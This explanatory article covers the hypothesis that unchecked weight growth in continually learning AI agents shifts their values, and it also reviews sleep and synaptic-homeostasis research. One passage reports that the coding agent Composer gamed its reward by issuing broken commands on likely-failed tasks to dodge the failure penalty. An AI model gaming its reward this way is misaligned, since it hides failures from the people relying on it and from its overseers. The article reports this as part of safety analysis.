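# Value and preference drift from unchecked weight growth in continually learning agents

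## What is the hypothesis, and where does it come from?

Value drift from unchecked weight growth is a conjectured failure in AI agents that keep learning after release. Learning changes an agent's weights, the numbers inside its neural network, and these tend to get bigger. The conjecture is that if nothing scales them back, the parts of the agent that judge outcomes will distort sooner than the parts that perceive or act, and the agent's preferences will change. The clearest statement of the idea is an online comment about sleep, depression and mania. The rest of its vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from rewards.

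### Weights, and agents that keep changing them

A neural network consists of simple units joined by connections. Each connection carries a weight, a number that fixes how strongly one unit affects the next. To train the network, a program runs it on some data, measures the error, and moves every weight a small step in the direction that would have made the error smaller:

w ← w − ηg

Here w is the list of weights, g is the gradient (the direction in which error rises fastest) and η is the step size. A large model goes through a huge number of these updates before anyone uses it.

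The weight norm is the overall size of a set of weights, usually the square root of the sum of their squares. Two weights of 3 and 4 have a norm of 5. Doubling both raises the norm to 10 but keeps the proportion between them the same. Normalization is any operation that holds weights, or the signals passing between units, to a fixed scale. The simplest version divides each weight by the norm, which turns 3 and 4 into 0.6 and 0.8. *ScheduleFree+* (2026) notes that in networks with normalization layers, a layer's effective learning rate falls as its weight norm grows, so the same update changes the proportions among large weights less than among small ones.

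Most deployed systems no longer update. AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, played with fixed weights. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, call this practice "train-then-fix" and use a toy network with 64 adjustable numbers to explain the alternative. If the step size shrinks to zero, the network settles on one final set of numbers and uses it for every later action. They count an agent as a continual learner only if it never settles, which happens in their example when the learning algorithm keeps tuning its own step size and the step size never reaches zero.

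Composer, a commercial coding agent made by the company Cursor, already comes close to this. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor collects billions of tokens (fragments of text) from users' sessions with the current version and turns the users' reactions into rewards. Cursor then uses the rewards to adjust all the weights, tests the result for regressions and releases it. The cycle takes about five hours, so Composer's weights can change several times a day.

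### Four things that go by the name of "values"

Whether weight growth could change such an agent's values depends on which of four different things the word means.

The reward signal is the number an agent receives after it acts. It comes from the environment or from code the designers wrote, and it defines what the agent is learning to obtain. Weight growth in the agent's network can affect which rewards the agent later collects, but not how reward is defined.

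The critic is a network that estimates future reward. For a situation s it computes

V(s) = E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …]

where r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards to come, E is the average over what might happen, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes distant rewards count for less. Q(s, a) is the same estimate for taking action a in situation s. A walk to a restaurant may earn nothing in itself and still have a high value, because dinner is at the end of it. The critic has weights, and a continually learning agent keeps updating them, so growth can reach it directly.

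A reward model is a network that developers train on human judgements to stand in for them. They commonly hold it fixed while the agent learns from its scores, so growth in the agent's weights does not affect it. The reward model would be exposed to weight growth only if its own training continued. But it is not necessarily safe over long runs. *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports training for five passes over the data, guided by a learned preference model. Results began to decline at the second pass with a 2-billion-parameter model and at the third with an 8-billion-parameter model. The paper traces the decline to the training signal coming to rely on a single part of the preference model's scoring. A controller that spread the emphasis again kept the agent improving. This is a form of drift, but its mechanism is different from weight growth.

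Finally, an agent shows preferences in its choices when it reliably takes one option over another. Every part of the agent contributes to these preferences, including the critic, perception, and the actor (the part that selects actions), so weight growth in any of them could change what the agent chooses. These preferences can also change while every weight stays fixed. *Agent Drift* (2026) describes groups of language-model agents whose behaviour degrades over long interactions without retraining, and attributes this to the accumulating text and shared memory that condition each new output.

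People disagree about how directly the critic determines choices. The forum post *Human preferences as RL critic values* holds that human preferences are largely a critic's estimates. One reader objected that heroin would greatly excite their reward system, yet they don't want it. On this view, the aversion is in the actor and comes from everything the critic has taught it so far. The poster replied that the critic trained the actor in the first place, and that it still scores any outcome a person imagines before acting. Both can be right, but in artificial agents the difference affects how quickly a distorted critic would change choices. The change would be immediate in an agent that plans by scoring imagined outcomes, but would come slowly, through further training, in one that runs on habits learned from an earlier, undistorted critic.

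The hypothesis is about an agent's evaluative components, meaning any parts that score states, actions or outcomes, such as critics and reward models.

### The comment about sleep

Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, uses "valence" to mean the brain's running judgement of a thought as good or bad. In *[Valence series] 1. Introduction*, he treats it as a control signal. For example, when someone lying in bed thinks of getting up, the thought persists if its valence is positive, and the person probably gets up. If its valence is negative, the brain drops the thought and looks for another. Byrnes places valence somewhere between a reward function and a critic. Innate circuits set it directly in response to pain, or to food when the person is hungry, but it also depends on what the person expects later. In *[Valence series] 2. Valence & Normativity*, he calls it "the ultimate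 currency for all normativity in the brain". If he is right, anything that distorts valence also changes what a person chooses.

The fifth post, *[Valence series] 5. "Valence Disorders" in Mental Health & Personality* (2023), describes what such distortions would look like. If the valence of every thought shifts downward, the person rejects almost every plan as it forms, and even standing up takes willpower. Byrnes finds this a good match for depression. If valence shifts upward, whatever plan comes to mind seems excellent and the person acts on it, as in mania. Byrnes called the post speculative and made no claim about what causes the shifts.

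A reader's comment beneath the post proposed disrupted sleep as the cause, at least for most people today. In the commenter's account, the brain gathers experience during the day and indexes it in the hippocampus, a region important for recent memory. Meanwhile, synapses (the connections between neurons) grow stronger on average, and nothing corrects this growth as it happens. In non-REM sleep, the hippocampus replays the day's episodes to train the cortex. REM sleep then scales connections down and prunes the weakest. If sleep fails to do this properly, the imbalance builds over weeks or months, valence goes wrong, and mania or depression follows. The commenter cited four clinical facts in support: a night without sleep temporarily lifts depression, mania suppresses sleep, doctors had early success treating severe mania with sedatives, and lithium, a standard treatment for bipolar disorder,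 steadies the body clock.

According to the commenter, this would upset mood but not eyesight because brain regions learn at very different speeds. Areas close to the senses and muscles settle early in life and change little in adults. Higher regions, such as the prefrontal cortex, hold current plans and their expected consequences, which have to change all the time. The commenter believes these regions also compute the valence of possible actions. Because they change fastest, they would go out of balance first. The commenter added that if a manic person stays awake long enough, the disturbance spreads and becomes something like the psychosis of schizophrenia.

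The commenter conceded that the specific claim that failed pruning distorts valence was not mainstream, but thought it fairly obvious from deep learning, where unstable training is a familiar failure. The hypothesis therefore drew on artificial networks from the start, using them to reason about the brain.

That step is also the least supported part of the comment. Byrnes's account of mania requires valence to rise for all thoughts. Stronger synapses would more naturally multiply valence, making appealing thoughts more appealing and aversive ones more aversive. Byrnes matched this pattern of extremes to narcissistic personality disorder, but stopped endorsing the match in May 2026. For synaptic growth to produce mania, it would have to favour connections that raise valence over those that lower it, and the commenter gave no reason why it should.

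A more basic doubt is whether the brain has a distinct evaluative component to which this could happen. In *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*, Benjamin Hayden and Yael Niv dispute that particular neurons or regions exist to encode value. The activity of many neurons varies with how much an animal or person values something in a given task, but they argue that this doesn't show that the neurons' function is to encode value. This doubt doesn't apply to an artificial critic, because its designers built it to estimate reward. The idea of an evaluative component may therefore fit machines better than the brains that inspired it.

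The reply directly beneath the comment made a different objection. Even if REM sleep is an important place to intervene against depression and mania, it doesn't follow that abnormal REM sleep is usually the root cause, just as aspirin can lower a fever that wasn't caused by a lack of aspirin. The commenter answered that mood disorders can have several causes, including stimulant drugs, but that electric light and the poor sleep it brings best explain their modern increase. The commenter also quoted a review in which the strongest pathway runs from disturbed sleep to psychiatric illness. Even if that is correct, it connects sleep to mood but doesn't address synaptic strength, which was the novel part of the claim. The reply's objection also applies to artificial agents. If rescaling an agent's weights steadies its behaviour, weight growth may have caused the problem, or rescaling may help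 with many kinds of problems.

### Scott Alexander's earlier version

The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander had earlier proposed a more tentative version in *Sleep Is The Mate Of Death*. Alexander was trying to explain why about 70% of treatment-resistant depressions lift completely if the patient stays awake long enough, then return with sleep. The explanation drew on a review by Rantamäki and Kohtala and on neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's synaptic homeostasis hypothesis, which holds that sleep reverses the net strengthening of synapses during waking.

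Alexander gives the example of dividing three synaptic weights of 90, 50 and 30 by 100. The new weights, 0.9, 0.5 and 0.3, have the same ratios, so the network holds the same information but uses less energy. Alexander suggests that the brain would have to do this offline, because a network cannot rescale itself while it is running. Scaling every weight by the same factor, up or down, would preserve what the brain has learned. So if weight growth changes mood or preference, either the growth must be uneven or the absolute size of the weights must matter.

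Alexander chooses the absolute level. Several lines of evidence suggest that depressed brains have too few synapses or weak ones. On this account, depression is a deficit that a night's pruning would worsen and a night awake would not. Alexander leaves open whether mania is the corresponding surplus. Answering that would require understanding the balance between excitation and inhibition in the brain. The essay also contains a difficulty for the later comment. Tononi's reading of the evidence puts the rescaling in non-REM sleep, whereas a theory that blames REM sleep for weakening synapses would fit neatly with the findings that depressed people have more REM sleep and that common antidepressants reduce it.

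### Four links

Applied to artificial agents, the hypothesis is a chain of four claims:

1. The agent's weights grow as it goes on learning.
2. Nothing corrects the growth.
3. The growth affects evaluative components unequally, either more than the rest of the agent or in a way that changes their relative judgements.
4. The agent's choices change as a result.

No known study has examined all four claims in a single system. The evidence comes from different systems, and evidence for one claim does not support the next.

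Weight growth is the easy part of the hypothesis to support. *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last* (2026) found that the weight norm rose rapidly when researchers made one factual edit after another to a language model. In the same paper, rescaling each edit stopped the growth, so in artificial systems engineers can largely decide whether growth goes uncorrected.

The claim about unequal effects needs the most work. The commenter's argument for it rests on anatomy, where fast-changing regions are separate from settled ones. Many artificial agents have no such separation. The actor and the critic are often two small output stages on top of one shared network, so growth in the shared part affects both, and any difference between them has to arise in the last layers or in how each responds to larger inputs. When designers keep the two networks separate, they also choose how fast each learns.

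It is easier to detect a change in an agent's choices than to identify its cause. *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment* (2026) measured language models on 15 aspects of alignment before and after further training. Training on example answers produced the largest and fastest shifts, reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers produced much smaller ones, and a penalty for straying from the original model's outputs removed part of the damage. The training method clearly mattered, whether or not weight size did too. Cursor's agent, Composer, is an even clearer case. Jackson and colleagues originally discarded any example in which the agent issued an invalid command, so Composer learned to issue broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail to avoid the penalty for failure. Later it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it was not penalized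 for code it had not written. An outside observer would have seen a change in preferences, but the cause was a flaw in the reward, and Cursor dealt with both problems by correcting how it scored the agent.

### The case for letting deployed agents learn

Freezing the weights at release would avoid all this, but Behdin and colleagues argue that it is a mistake for many systems. They focus on what they call measurable deployment, in which the world is too complicated for the agent ever to find the best policy, but it keeps receiving a reward signal after release. Unlike a program that has solved checkers, a recommendation system has to keep learning because its own suggestions change what users like, seasons and markets change, its owners revise its goals, and it encounters situations that no training covered. A frozen policy therefore gets worse until somebody notices and retrains it.

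Continually learning agents are already used commercially. In 2021, the ride-hailing company Lyft began matching drivers with riders using an algorithm that updates its value estimates as results come in. Drivers completed millions more rides a year, and Lyft's annual revenue rose by over $30 million. Cursor Tab, a code-completion system that handles more than 400 million requests a day, learns from users in cycles of one and a half to two hours. It learned to make 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. More radical versions also have research funding. *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for founding modern reinforcement learning, left Keen Technologies in July to build an agent that learns continuously in real time on about 20 watts.

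Behdin and colleagues address the safety objection that engineers can exhaustively test a fixed policy before release, but not one that keeps changing. They answer that a fixed policy also becomes unsafe in a changing world, and they recommend continuous monitoring with a fallback policy. Lyft's engineers admitted that "trusting an algorithm that can update itself is difficult" and ran extensive experiments before the global rollout. The answer from Behdin and colleagues is fair but incomplete, because every source of change on the list lies in the world, in the agent's effect on the world, or in its owners' wishes. The list omits a critic whose judgements shift because of its own accumulated updates, and monitoring that relies on that critic's scores could miss the shift.

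Forbidding values from changing is also not enough, because owners sometimes revise goals deliberately. *Beyond Static Models* (2026), a survey of continual learning in language models, describes the task as deciding which values to preserve, which to update and which to apply only in certain contexts. *Artificial Id* (2026) proposes that what the agent learns about a changing world should remain open to revision, while the constraints that learning must never trade away should be in a fixed part of the architecture that adaptive preferences cannot change.

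## When does a change in weight size change what an agent prefers?

Weight growth can reverse some of an agent's preferences if it enlarges one component of the agent's scores more than another. This is direction drift, a change in relative evaluations that reverses some preferences. If growth multiplies all the scores by the same positive number, their order stays the same. This is scale drift, in which evaluations become larger or smaller but keep their order.

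An example constructed for illustration makes this concrete. A coding agent has to repair a database. Option A is a quick repair that risks losing some records. Option B is slower and leaves a few faults in place, but loses nothing. The agent scores each option as

score = task value − harm

Option A has a task value of 1.0 and a harm of 0.5, so it scores 0.5. Option B has a task value of 0.6 and no harm, so it scores 0.6. The agent prefers B by 0.1.

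How far a reward function moves is a poor guide to whether its direction or only its scale has drifted. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) point out in *STARC* that multiplying a reward function by a large positive constant moves it very far without changing how it ranks policies (ways of behaving), whereas multiplying a tiny reward function by −1 barely moves it but reverses the ranking. Their STARC distance removes differences that cannot affect the ranking, including overall scale. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) explains that the distance is 0 only when two reward functions rank all policies the same way, and 1 only when they rank them in opposite orders. The distance therefore detects direction drift but not scale drift.

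### Growth by the same factor everywhere

Suppose growth multiplies both scores by c. A greedy agent, which always takes the highest-scoring option, behaves exactly as before. Many agents instead choose at random, favouring higher scores, using the softmax rule:

P(a) = exp(βQ(a)) / Σ exp(βQ(a′))

The sum runs over all the options, and β sets how strongly a difference in score affects the choice. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls the rule a form of noisy optimality. Multiplying every Q by c has the same effect as multiplying β by c, so when c is above 1 the agent chooses the highest-scoring option more often. With β = 1 and a gap of 0.1, the agent chooses B 52.5% of the time. After tenfold growth the gap is 1 and it chooses B 73.1% of the time.

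In this example, growth makes the agent safer by making it take the risky repair less often. But if the agent had ranked A first by mistake, the same growth would make it try B less often, leaving it fewer chances to learn that B was better.

Some networks turn weight growth into exactly this kind of multiplication. A ReLU unit outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise, so doubling the input doubles the output. Fischer, Gadhikar and Burkholz (2021), in *Lottery Tickets with Nonzero Biases*, give the rule for a ReLU network with L layers and no biases (constants that a unit adds to its input):

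f(x; cθ) = cᴸ f(x; θ)

Here x is the input and θ the list of weights. Mathematicians call such a function homogeneous. Increasing the weights in every layer by 10% multiplies the output by 1.1³ = 1.331 in a three-layer network and by almost 10 in a 24-layer network.

Layers can also grow at different rates without causing direction drift. Fischer and colleagues show that if each layer is scaled by its own factor, the whole output is scaled by the product of those factors. In *Effects of Parameter Norm Growth During Transformer Training*, Merrill, Ramanujan and colleagues (2020) found that weights in the language model T5 grew faster in later layers than in earlier ones. This need not change any relative judgement, since all the signals pass through the same layers in turn. Relative judgements can change when parallel paths grow by different amounts, such as one that carries task value and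 another that carries harm.

These calculations assume that training does not correct the growth. If a critic's estimates rose by a third, it would normally predict more reward than the agent received, and later updates would lower the estimates again, though runaway critics are an exception.

### Growth in one part of the evaluation

Now suppose that the part of the agent that computes task value grows by a factor g and the part that computes harm stays the same:

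score = g × task value − harm

At g = 1 the agent prefers B, which scores 0.6 to A's 0.5. The scores are equal when g − 0.5 = 0.6g, which gives g = 1.25, and above that the agent prefers A. At g = 2, for example, A scores 1.5 and B scores 1.2.

The agent's estimate of A's harm stays at 0.5, so a test of whether it knew that A could lose records would give the same result before and after the growth. Only the trade-off between task value and harm has changed. At g = 2, half a unit of task value is enough to offset one unit of harm. If both parts grow, only the ratio of their growth factors matters, and the agent switches to A when the task part's factor exceeds 1.25 times the harm part's. Unequal growth does not inherently make the agent more reckless, because the agent becomes more cautious if the harm part grows faster.

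*IncentRL* (Wu, Kang and Yin, 2026) works through a similar switch. One action earns a reward of 1 but incurs a penalty of about 1.39 for departing from the outcomes a designer prefers. The other has no reward or penalty. The agent takes the rewarded action when the weight on the penalty is below about 0.72, and the other action when it is above that. Multiplying the reward and the weight by the same constant doesn't change the choice. Wu and colleagues also prove that if the best action in every situation leads by more than the weighted penalty could ever subtract, the penalty can't change which action is best. Close decisions are therefore the easiest to change. In the database example, 25% growth is enough because B leads by only 0.1. If B's task value were 0.9, the switch would take fivefold growth.

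Engineers who train on several rewards at once already correct for differences in scale. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes subtracting each reward's average and dividing by its spread before adding the rewards together, so that none dominates merely because its numbers are larger. The method comes from *GDPO* (2026), which found that a common alternative can give different combinations of rewards the same training signal. The method requires a separate number for each reward, so engineers can't use it to rescale harm in a critic that learns only the total.

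### How uniform growth can still change trade-offs

Uniform weight growth leaves an agent's preferences unchanged only if everything that enters the decision grows in proportion. Fixed penalties, biases and saturating units all break this condition.

Suppose that a three-layer network estimates task value, and separate code subtracts a fixed penalty of 0.5 for harm. The network estimates option A at 1.0 and option B at 0.6, but only A incurs the penalty, so the agent prefers B by 0.6 to 0.5. If every weight in the network then grows by 10%, the network's output grows by a factor of 1.331 while the penalty stays the same, and the agent now prefers A by 0.83 to 0.80. Growth of just under 8% per layer would have been enough to reverse the preference.

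Fixed thresholds have a similar weakness. Suppose the agent must ask a person before taking any action that scores below 0.8. At first this rule applies to both repairs, but after the scores double it applies to neither.

Kim and Barke (2026), in *Understanding Enrichment in Reinforcement Learning*, derive the same effect for a penalty used in training. Developers often reward a language model for good answers and penalize it for straying from its starting point. If something multiplies the reward term by α, the update becomes

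α∇R − λ∇K = α(∇R − (λ/α)∇K)

where ∇R is the direction that raises reward fastest, ∇K is the direction that raises the penalty fastest and λ is the penalty's strength. The penalty now has only 1/α of its intended strength relative to the reward, and no change in the learning rate restores it. In simulations with α above 1, the true objective peaked after about 70 steps and then fell, while the distorted objective kept rising. A developer who monitored only the distorted version would have thought that training was going well. The enlarged reward in this work came from oversampling successful answers, so it isn't evidence that weight growth has this effect in practice. But the algebra applies to anything that enlarges the reward term alone.

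*Viability of Future Actions* (Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues, 2025) reports a comparable result in a small grid world with a cliff. The agent received a bonus for keeping its actions varied and a penalty for going over the edge. A large enough weight on the bonus overcame any fixed penalty, so the penalty had to rise with that weight. Setting a very large penalty from the start doesn't fully solve the problem, because it can make learned value estimates numerically unstable.

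Biases cause trouble because they pass through fewer layers than the input does. Suppose a two-layer ReLU network has a separate output for each repair. The input contributes 0.5 to A and 0.3 to B, and a bias in the last layer adds another 0.3 to B. The scores are again 0.5 and 0.6. Now multiply every weight and bias by c:

A = 0.5c²

B = 0.3c² + 0.3c

The input's contribution grows twice, once in each layer, but the bias grows only once. A overtakes B when c passes 1.5. In *The Asymmetric Maximum Margin Bias of Quasi-Homogeneous Neural Networks*, Kunin, Yamamura and colleagues (2022) calculate that doubling such a network's output while keeping the network in proportion requires doubling the final bias and increasing all the other parameters by about 41%. Training doesn't coordinate parameters in this way to preserve old trade-offs. Kunin and colleagues also prove that idealized training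 of a classifier comes to minimize the size of only some parameters in networks with biases, whereas it treats all parameters alike in networks without biases.

Biases may matter less in large models than this small example suggests. Merrill and colleagues compared randomly initialized transformers, the type of network behind most language models, with and without biases. Both responded to weight scaling in much the same way, which the researchers called a puzzle. Biases could still matter more after training.

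A saturating unit, such as tanh, which never exceeds 1, levels off as its input grows. Suppose the harm signal passes through a tanh unit, where an input of 0.549 produces A's harm score of 0.5, while task value has no ceiling. Doubling the weights that feed both parts raises A's task value to 2.0 and B's to 1.2, but raises A's harm score only to 0.8. Both options now score 1.2, and any further growth makes the agent prefer A. Saturation also makes different harms score nearly the same. Inputs of 1 and 2 originally give harm scores of 0.76 and 0.96, but after the weights grow tenfold, both scores are almost exactly 1.

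Merrill and colleagues prove that if all of a network's parameters grow without limit at the same rate, the network approaches a saturated version of itself, in which smooth units behave like switches. To see how close trained language models were to this state, they multiplied the weights by 1,000 and compared the internal signals before and after. In the final layers of T5 and XLNet, the similarity was at least 0.9, where 1 means the signals point in the same direction. These models were therefore already close to saturation, but the experiment didn't measure whether this had affected any preference.

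### Growth before a normalization layer

If a normalization layer follows the growing weights, it divides out the extra size. Lyle, Zheng and colleagues (2024) write this as f(cθ) = f(θ) in *Normalization and effective learning rates in reinforcement learning*. So the database agent's scores stay at 0.5 and 0.6, and its choices don't change.

Weight growth does slow later learning, because the gradient shrinks to 1/c of its former size and this lowers the effective learning rate. Suppose a new version of the database makes B as risky as A. An agent with larger weights would take longer to learn this and would keep choosing B in the meantime, so its preference would be out of date even though growth had never changed a score.

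Normalization also doesn't undo every effect of weight growth. It rescales all the signals in a layer together, so if the task-value signals have grown and the harm signals have not, the ratio between them stays changed. It also doesn't limit the weights after the last normalization layer, which still set the size of the output. Normalization layers often include adjustable scales, which Lyle and colleagues had to control separately from the ordinary weights.

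### Weights can change while behaviour stays the same

Weights can also grow without changing behaviour. *Why flatness does and does not correlate with generalization* (2021) describes one way to do this in a ReLU network, which is to multiply one layer's weights and biases by 5 and divide the next layer's weights by 5. The network still gives exactly the same output for every input, though its weight norm may be much larger.

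Something loosely similar happens in brains. Neuroscientists call it representational drift when the way neurons encode a task gradually changes but performance on the task stays the same. *Learning continually with representational drift* (van der Veldt, van de Ven and colleagues, 2025) reviews reports of it in rodents, monkeys, songbirds, humans and zebrafish. Individual neurons change what they respond to over days or weeks, yet the information available from a large population often stays fairly stable. There are exceptions to this drift, such as in bats on fixed flight routes, whose neurons keep a very stable map of space.

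According to the review, drift is faster in the hippocampus and association areas of the cortex than in sensory and motor areas. The sleep comment claims that the brain's fastest-changing regions go wrong first. But drift by definition occurs without a decline in performance, so rapid change in a region is not enough to show that its judgements have become distorted.

Artificial agents can drift in this way too, depending on how engineers prevent forgetting. Van der Veldt and colleagues note that freezing parts of a network, or penalizing changes to important weights, counteracts representational drift. Replaying old examples allows it, because later layers can adjust as earlier ones change. An agent trained with replay could therefore have very different weights after a year and still make the same choices.

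### Telling scale drift from direction drift

Identifying the kind of drift requires tracking each module's weight norm, the gaps between the agent's scores, and the agent's choices on a fixed set of paired options. Suppose the database agent has a third option, C, which fixes very little, does no harm, and has a task value of 0.2. The table compares the score gaps before growth with those after two kinds of doubling.

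| Score gap | Before growth | All scores doubled | Task value alone doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| B minus A | 0.1 | 0.2 | −0.3 |
| B minus C | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| A minus C | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1.1 |

Scale drift multiplies every gap by the same number, while direction drift changes the gaps by different factors and can reverse their signs. Comparing B with C cannot distinguish the two, because neither option does any harm. A test with only harmless options would miss the change in how the agent weighs harm. To detect that change, a test needs pairs that trade harm against task value, including some in which the options are nearly tied.

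Kim and Barke separate scale from direction in training updates with a formula that also works for a list of score gaps:

new = α × old + r

The number α is the common scaling factor that fits best, and r is what remains after that scaling. When all the scores double, α is 2 and r is zero. When only task value doubles, α is about 2.4 and r is not zero, which indicates direction drift. In one of their simulations, Kim and Barke made all updates the same length so that only direction could differ. After the distorted updates, the model produced answers worth 0.5, compared with 1 after the correct updates.

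Researchers who can't access an agent's scores can estimate them from its choices. *Utility Engineering* (2025) fits a Thurstonian model, which gives each outcome an average utility plus random variation, to a language model's choices between pairs. The procedure concentrates on pairs whose utilities look close and outcomes it has rarely compared. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) uses a fixed bank of 500 items and 12,500 comparisons, and calculates a decisiveness score from 0 for an ambivalent model to 1 for a fully consistent one. If decisiveness rises and the order of the items stays the same, the cause is probably scale drift. A change in order larger than chance would produce suggests direction drift.

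That proviso is hard to meet. Distinguishing a 52.5% preference from a coin toss with the usual 95% confidence takes about 1,500 repeated choices. In comparisons of fine-tuned language models, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) attributes between 73% and 96% of the variability to the models' own randomness. Testers therefore need to run the unchanged agent repeatedly to learn how much its answers vary by chance. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) recounts a disagreement among researchers about whether language models' preferences are stable across test set-ups, so testers also need to keep the wording and setting fixed.

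Module norms show where weights have grown, but the ReLU rescaling trick shows that norms cannot establish what effect the growth had. A more direct test would be to copy the agent, shrink the enlarged module to its earlier norm without further training, scale down any bias terms in the right proportion, and repeat the paired choices. If the old preferences returned, the size of the weights was responsible. The cause would more likely be what the agent had learned if the new preferences remained.

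## Does sleep reduce the strength of synapses that grew during waking?

A brain that learns by strengthening synapses needs some way to weaken them again. In 1949 the psychologist Donald Hebb proposed that when one neuron repeatedly helps make another fire, the connection between them gets stronger. The stronger connection makes the two more likely to fire together, which strengthens it further.

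### Hebbian growth and Oja's correction

In its plainest form, the Hebbian rule is

w ← w + ηyx

where x is the list of input signals, and w and η are the weights and the step size as before. The neuron's output, y, is the sum of the inputs after multiplying each by its weight. Suppose there is a single input that always equals 1, and η is 0.1. Then y equals w, so each step adds 10% to the weight, and a weight of 1 grows to about 117 in 50 steps.

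With many inputs some weights can fall, but the norm of the whole list cannot. After one step its square is

|w|² + 2ηy² + η²y²|x|²

and the two added terms are never negative. The norm therefore grows every time the neuron responds at all.

In 1982 the Finnish computer scientist Erkki Oja published a corrected rule:

w ← w + ηy(x − yw)

The new term, −ηy²w, shrinks every weight by the same fraction. This shrinkage is larger than the Hebbian growth when the norm is above 1 and smaller when it is below 1, so with small steps the norm settles near 1. In the one-input example, a weight of 2 falls to 1.4 in one step. The neuron can still learn which inputs tend to occur together, because the proportions among the weights can still change.

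Oja's rule corrects weights while the neuron is learning, so it doesn't need sleep. Scott Alexander's suggestion that a network cannot rescale itself while running is therefore too strong. But the rule also shrinks the weight on a silent input whenever other inputs make the neuron respond. If the output is 1 and the learning rate η is 0.01, an unused weight loses 1% per step and falls to 37% of its original size after 100 steps.

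### The synaptic homeostasis hypothesis

Giulio Tononi and Chiara Cirelli think that brains avoid this kind of forgetting by weakening synapses mostly during sleep. Their 2014 paper, *Sleep and the Price of Plasticity*, gives the example of a day spent with a new acquaintance. By evening, many synapses that respond to the person's face, voice and clothes have grown stronger. If the brain then weakened the synapses it had used least that day, it would remember the acquaintance and forget old friends. During sleep, the brain is disconnected from its surroundings and its spontaneous activity draws on memories from a whole lifetime, so weakening synapses then is less biased towards the events of one day.

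According to the synaptic homeostasis hypothesis, synapses grow stronger overall during waking, and sleep reverses this increase. Some synapses can still weaken during waking or strengthen during sleep. Tononi and Cirelli argue that without the overall weakening, synapses would use too much energy, neurons would respond to too many different inputs, and little room would be left for new learning.

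The hypothesis predicts that synapses will be larger and more effective after waking than after sleep, whatever the time of day. It also predicts that slow waves, the large oscillations that scalp electrodes pick up in deep non-REM sleep, will be largest after long waking and largest in the regions that learned most. Tononi and Cirelli propose a feedback loop in which strong synapses make neurons fire in synchrony, synchronous firing produces large slow waves, and these waves weaken the synapses. As the synapses weaken, the waves get smaller and the process stops. Like Oja's rule, the loop applies less correction as the weights approach their baseline.

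### Smaller synapses and fewer receptors after sleep

Much of the molecular evidence concerns AMPA receptors, the proteins through which a neuron detects most fast excitatory signals. A synapse with more of them is usually stronger. Vyazovskiy and colleagues measured AMPA receptors containing the GluA1 subunit in the cortex and hippocampus of rats (*Molecular and electrophysiological evidence for net synaptic potentiation in wake*, 2008). Levels were 30–40% higher after waking than after sleep. They also stimulated the cortex electrically and found that the slope of its response increased with time awake and decreased with time asleep.

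The human evidence is similar but less direct. In a 2012 experiment that Tononi and Cirelli describe, Huber and colleagues applied magnetic pulses through the skull to people's frontal cortex. The early electrical response grew steadily steeper over 18 hours awake and returned to its starting level after a night of recovery sleep. Tononi and Cirelli acknowledge that such responses also depend on how excitable the neurons are, which chemicals such as noradrenaline can change quickly without changing the synapses.

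Electron microscopy avoids that problem by measuring synapses directly. De Vivo, Bellesi and colleagues (2017), in *Ultrastructural evidence for synaptic scaling across the wake/sleep cycle*, compared three groups of four mice, all about a month old. One group had slept for at least 75% of the previous seven hours or so, one had stayed awake naturally at night, and one had been kept awake during the day with new objects. Annotators who did not know which group a sample came from traced synapses in the motor and somatosensory cortex, and 6,920 were included in the final analysis. The contact area between the two neurons, a good indicator of synaptic strength, was 18.9% smaller after sleep than after natural waking and 17.5% smaller than after enforced waking. The two waking groups barely differed, although they were awake at opposite times of day, so the body clock is unlikely to explain the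 smaller contact area after sleep. Four mice per group is a small sample, but the statistical model accounted for similarities between synapses from the same animal.

Diering, Nirujogi and colleagues, working in a different laboratory, published *Homer1a drives homeostatic scaling-down of excitatory synapses during sleep* at the same time. They dissected the forebrains of adult mice four hours into the dark phase, when mice are mostly awake, or four hours into the light phase, when they mostly sleep. With eight brains in each condition, they found roughly 20% less of two AMPA receptor subunits at synapses in the sleep phase. They also tracked 383 dendritic spines, the small protrusions that receive most excitatory synapses, in the motor cortex of four living mice. The AMPA receptor subunit GluA1 declined on average during the sleep phase, falling in 58% of the spines and rising in the other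 42%.

Diering and colleagues also identified a possible mechanism, in which a protein called Homer1a moves into synapses during sleep. *Sleep Deprivation Handicaps Brain's Ability to Form New Memories*, published by Neuroscience News, reports that Homer1a levels were 250% higher in the synapses of sleeping mice than in those of waking mice. In mice without the Homer1a gene, AMPA receptors did not decline during sleep. Noradrenaline, which is high during waking, keeps the protein out of synapses, while adenosine, which builds up as an animal's need for sleep grows, lets it in.

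Diering and colleagues also tested how blocking this process affects a learned fear. They gave mice a single shock in a chamber, then gave some of them drugs that block the receptors through which Homer1a acts. A day later, mice treated during the sleep phase froze more than untreated mice, both in that chamber and in an unfamiliar one. The drugs had no effect when given just before the waking phase. Blocking downscaling may therefore have spread fear to a place where nothing bad had happened, which would be a change in relative evaluation. But the drugs raised synaptic GluA1 only slightly, and mice without Homer1a showed no such change in memory. Diering and colleagues suspect that those mice had compensated during development. That explanation is untested, so the drugs could have altered fear in some other way.

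### Frank's critique and the reply

In *Erasing Synapses in Sleep*, the sleep researcher Marcos Frank (2012) had already questioned much of this reasoning. He points out that most of the supporting findings then came from one research group, and that the hypothesis specified no single mechanism, so researchers could count any sign of weaker synapses after sleep as support. He also disputes the premise that waking learning mostly strengthens synapses. Learning that a signal no longer predicts danger, for example, often works by weakening them.

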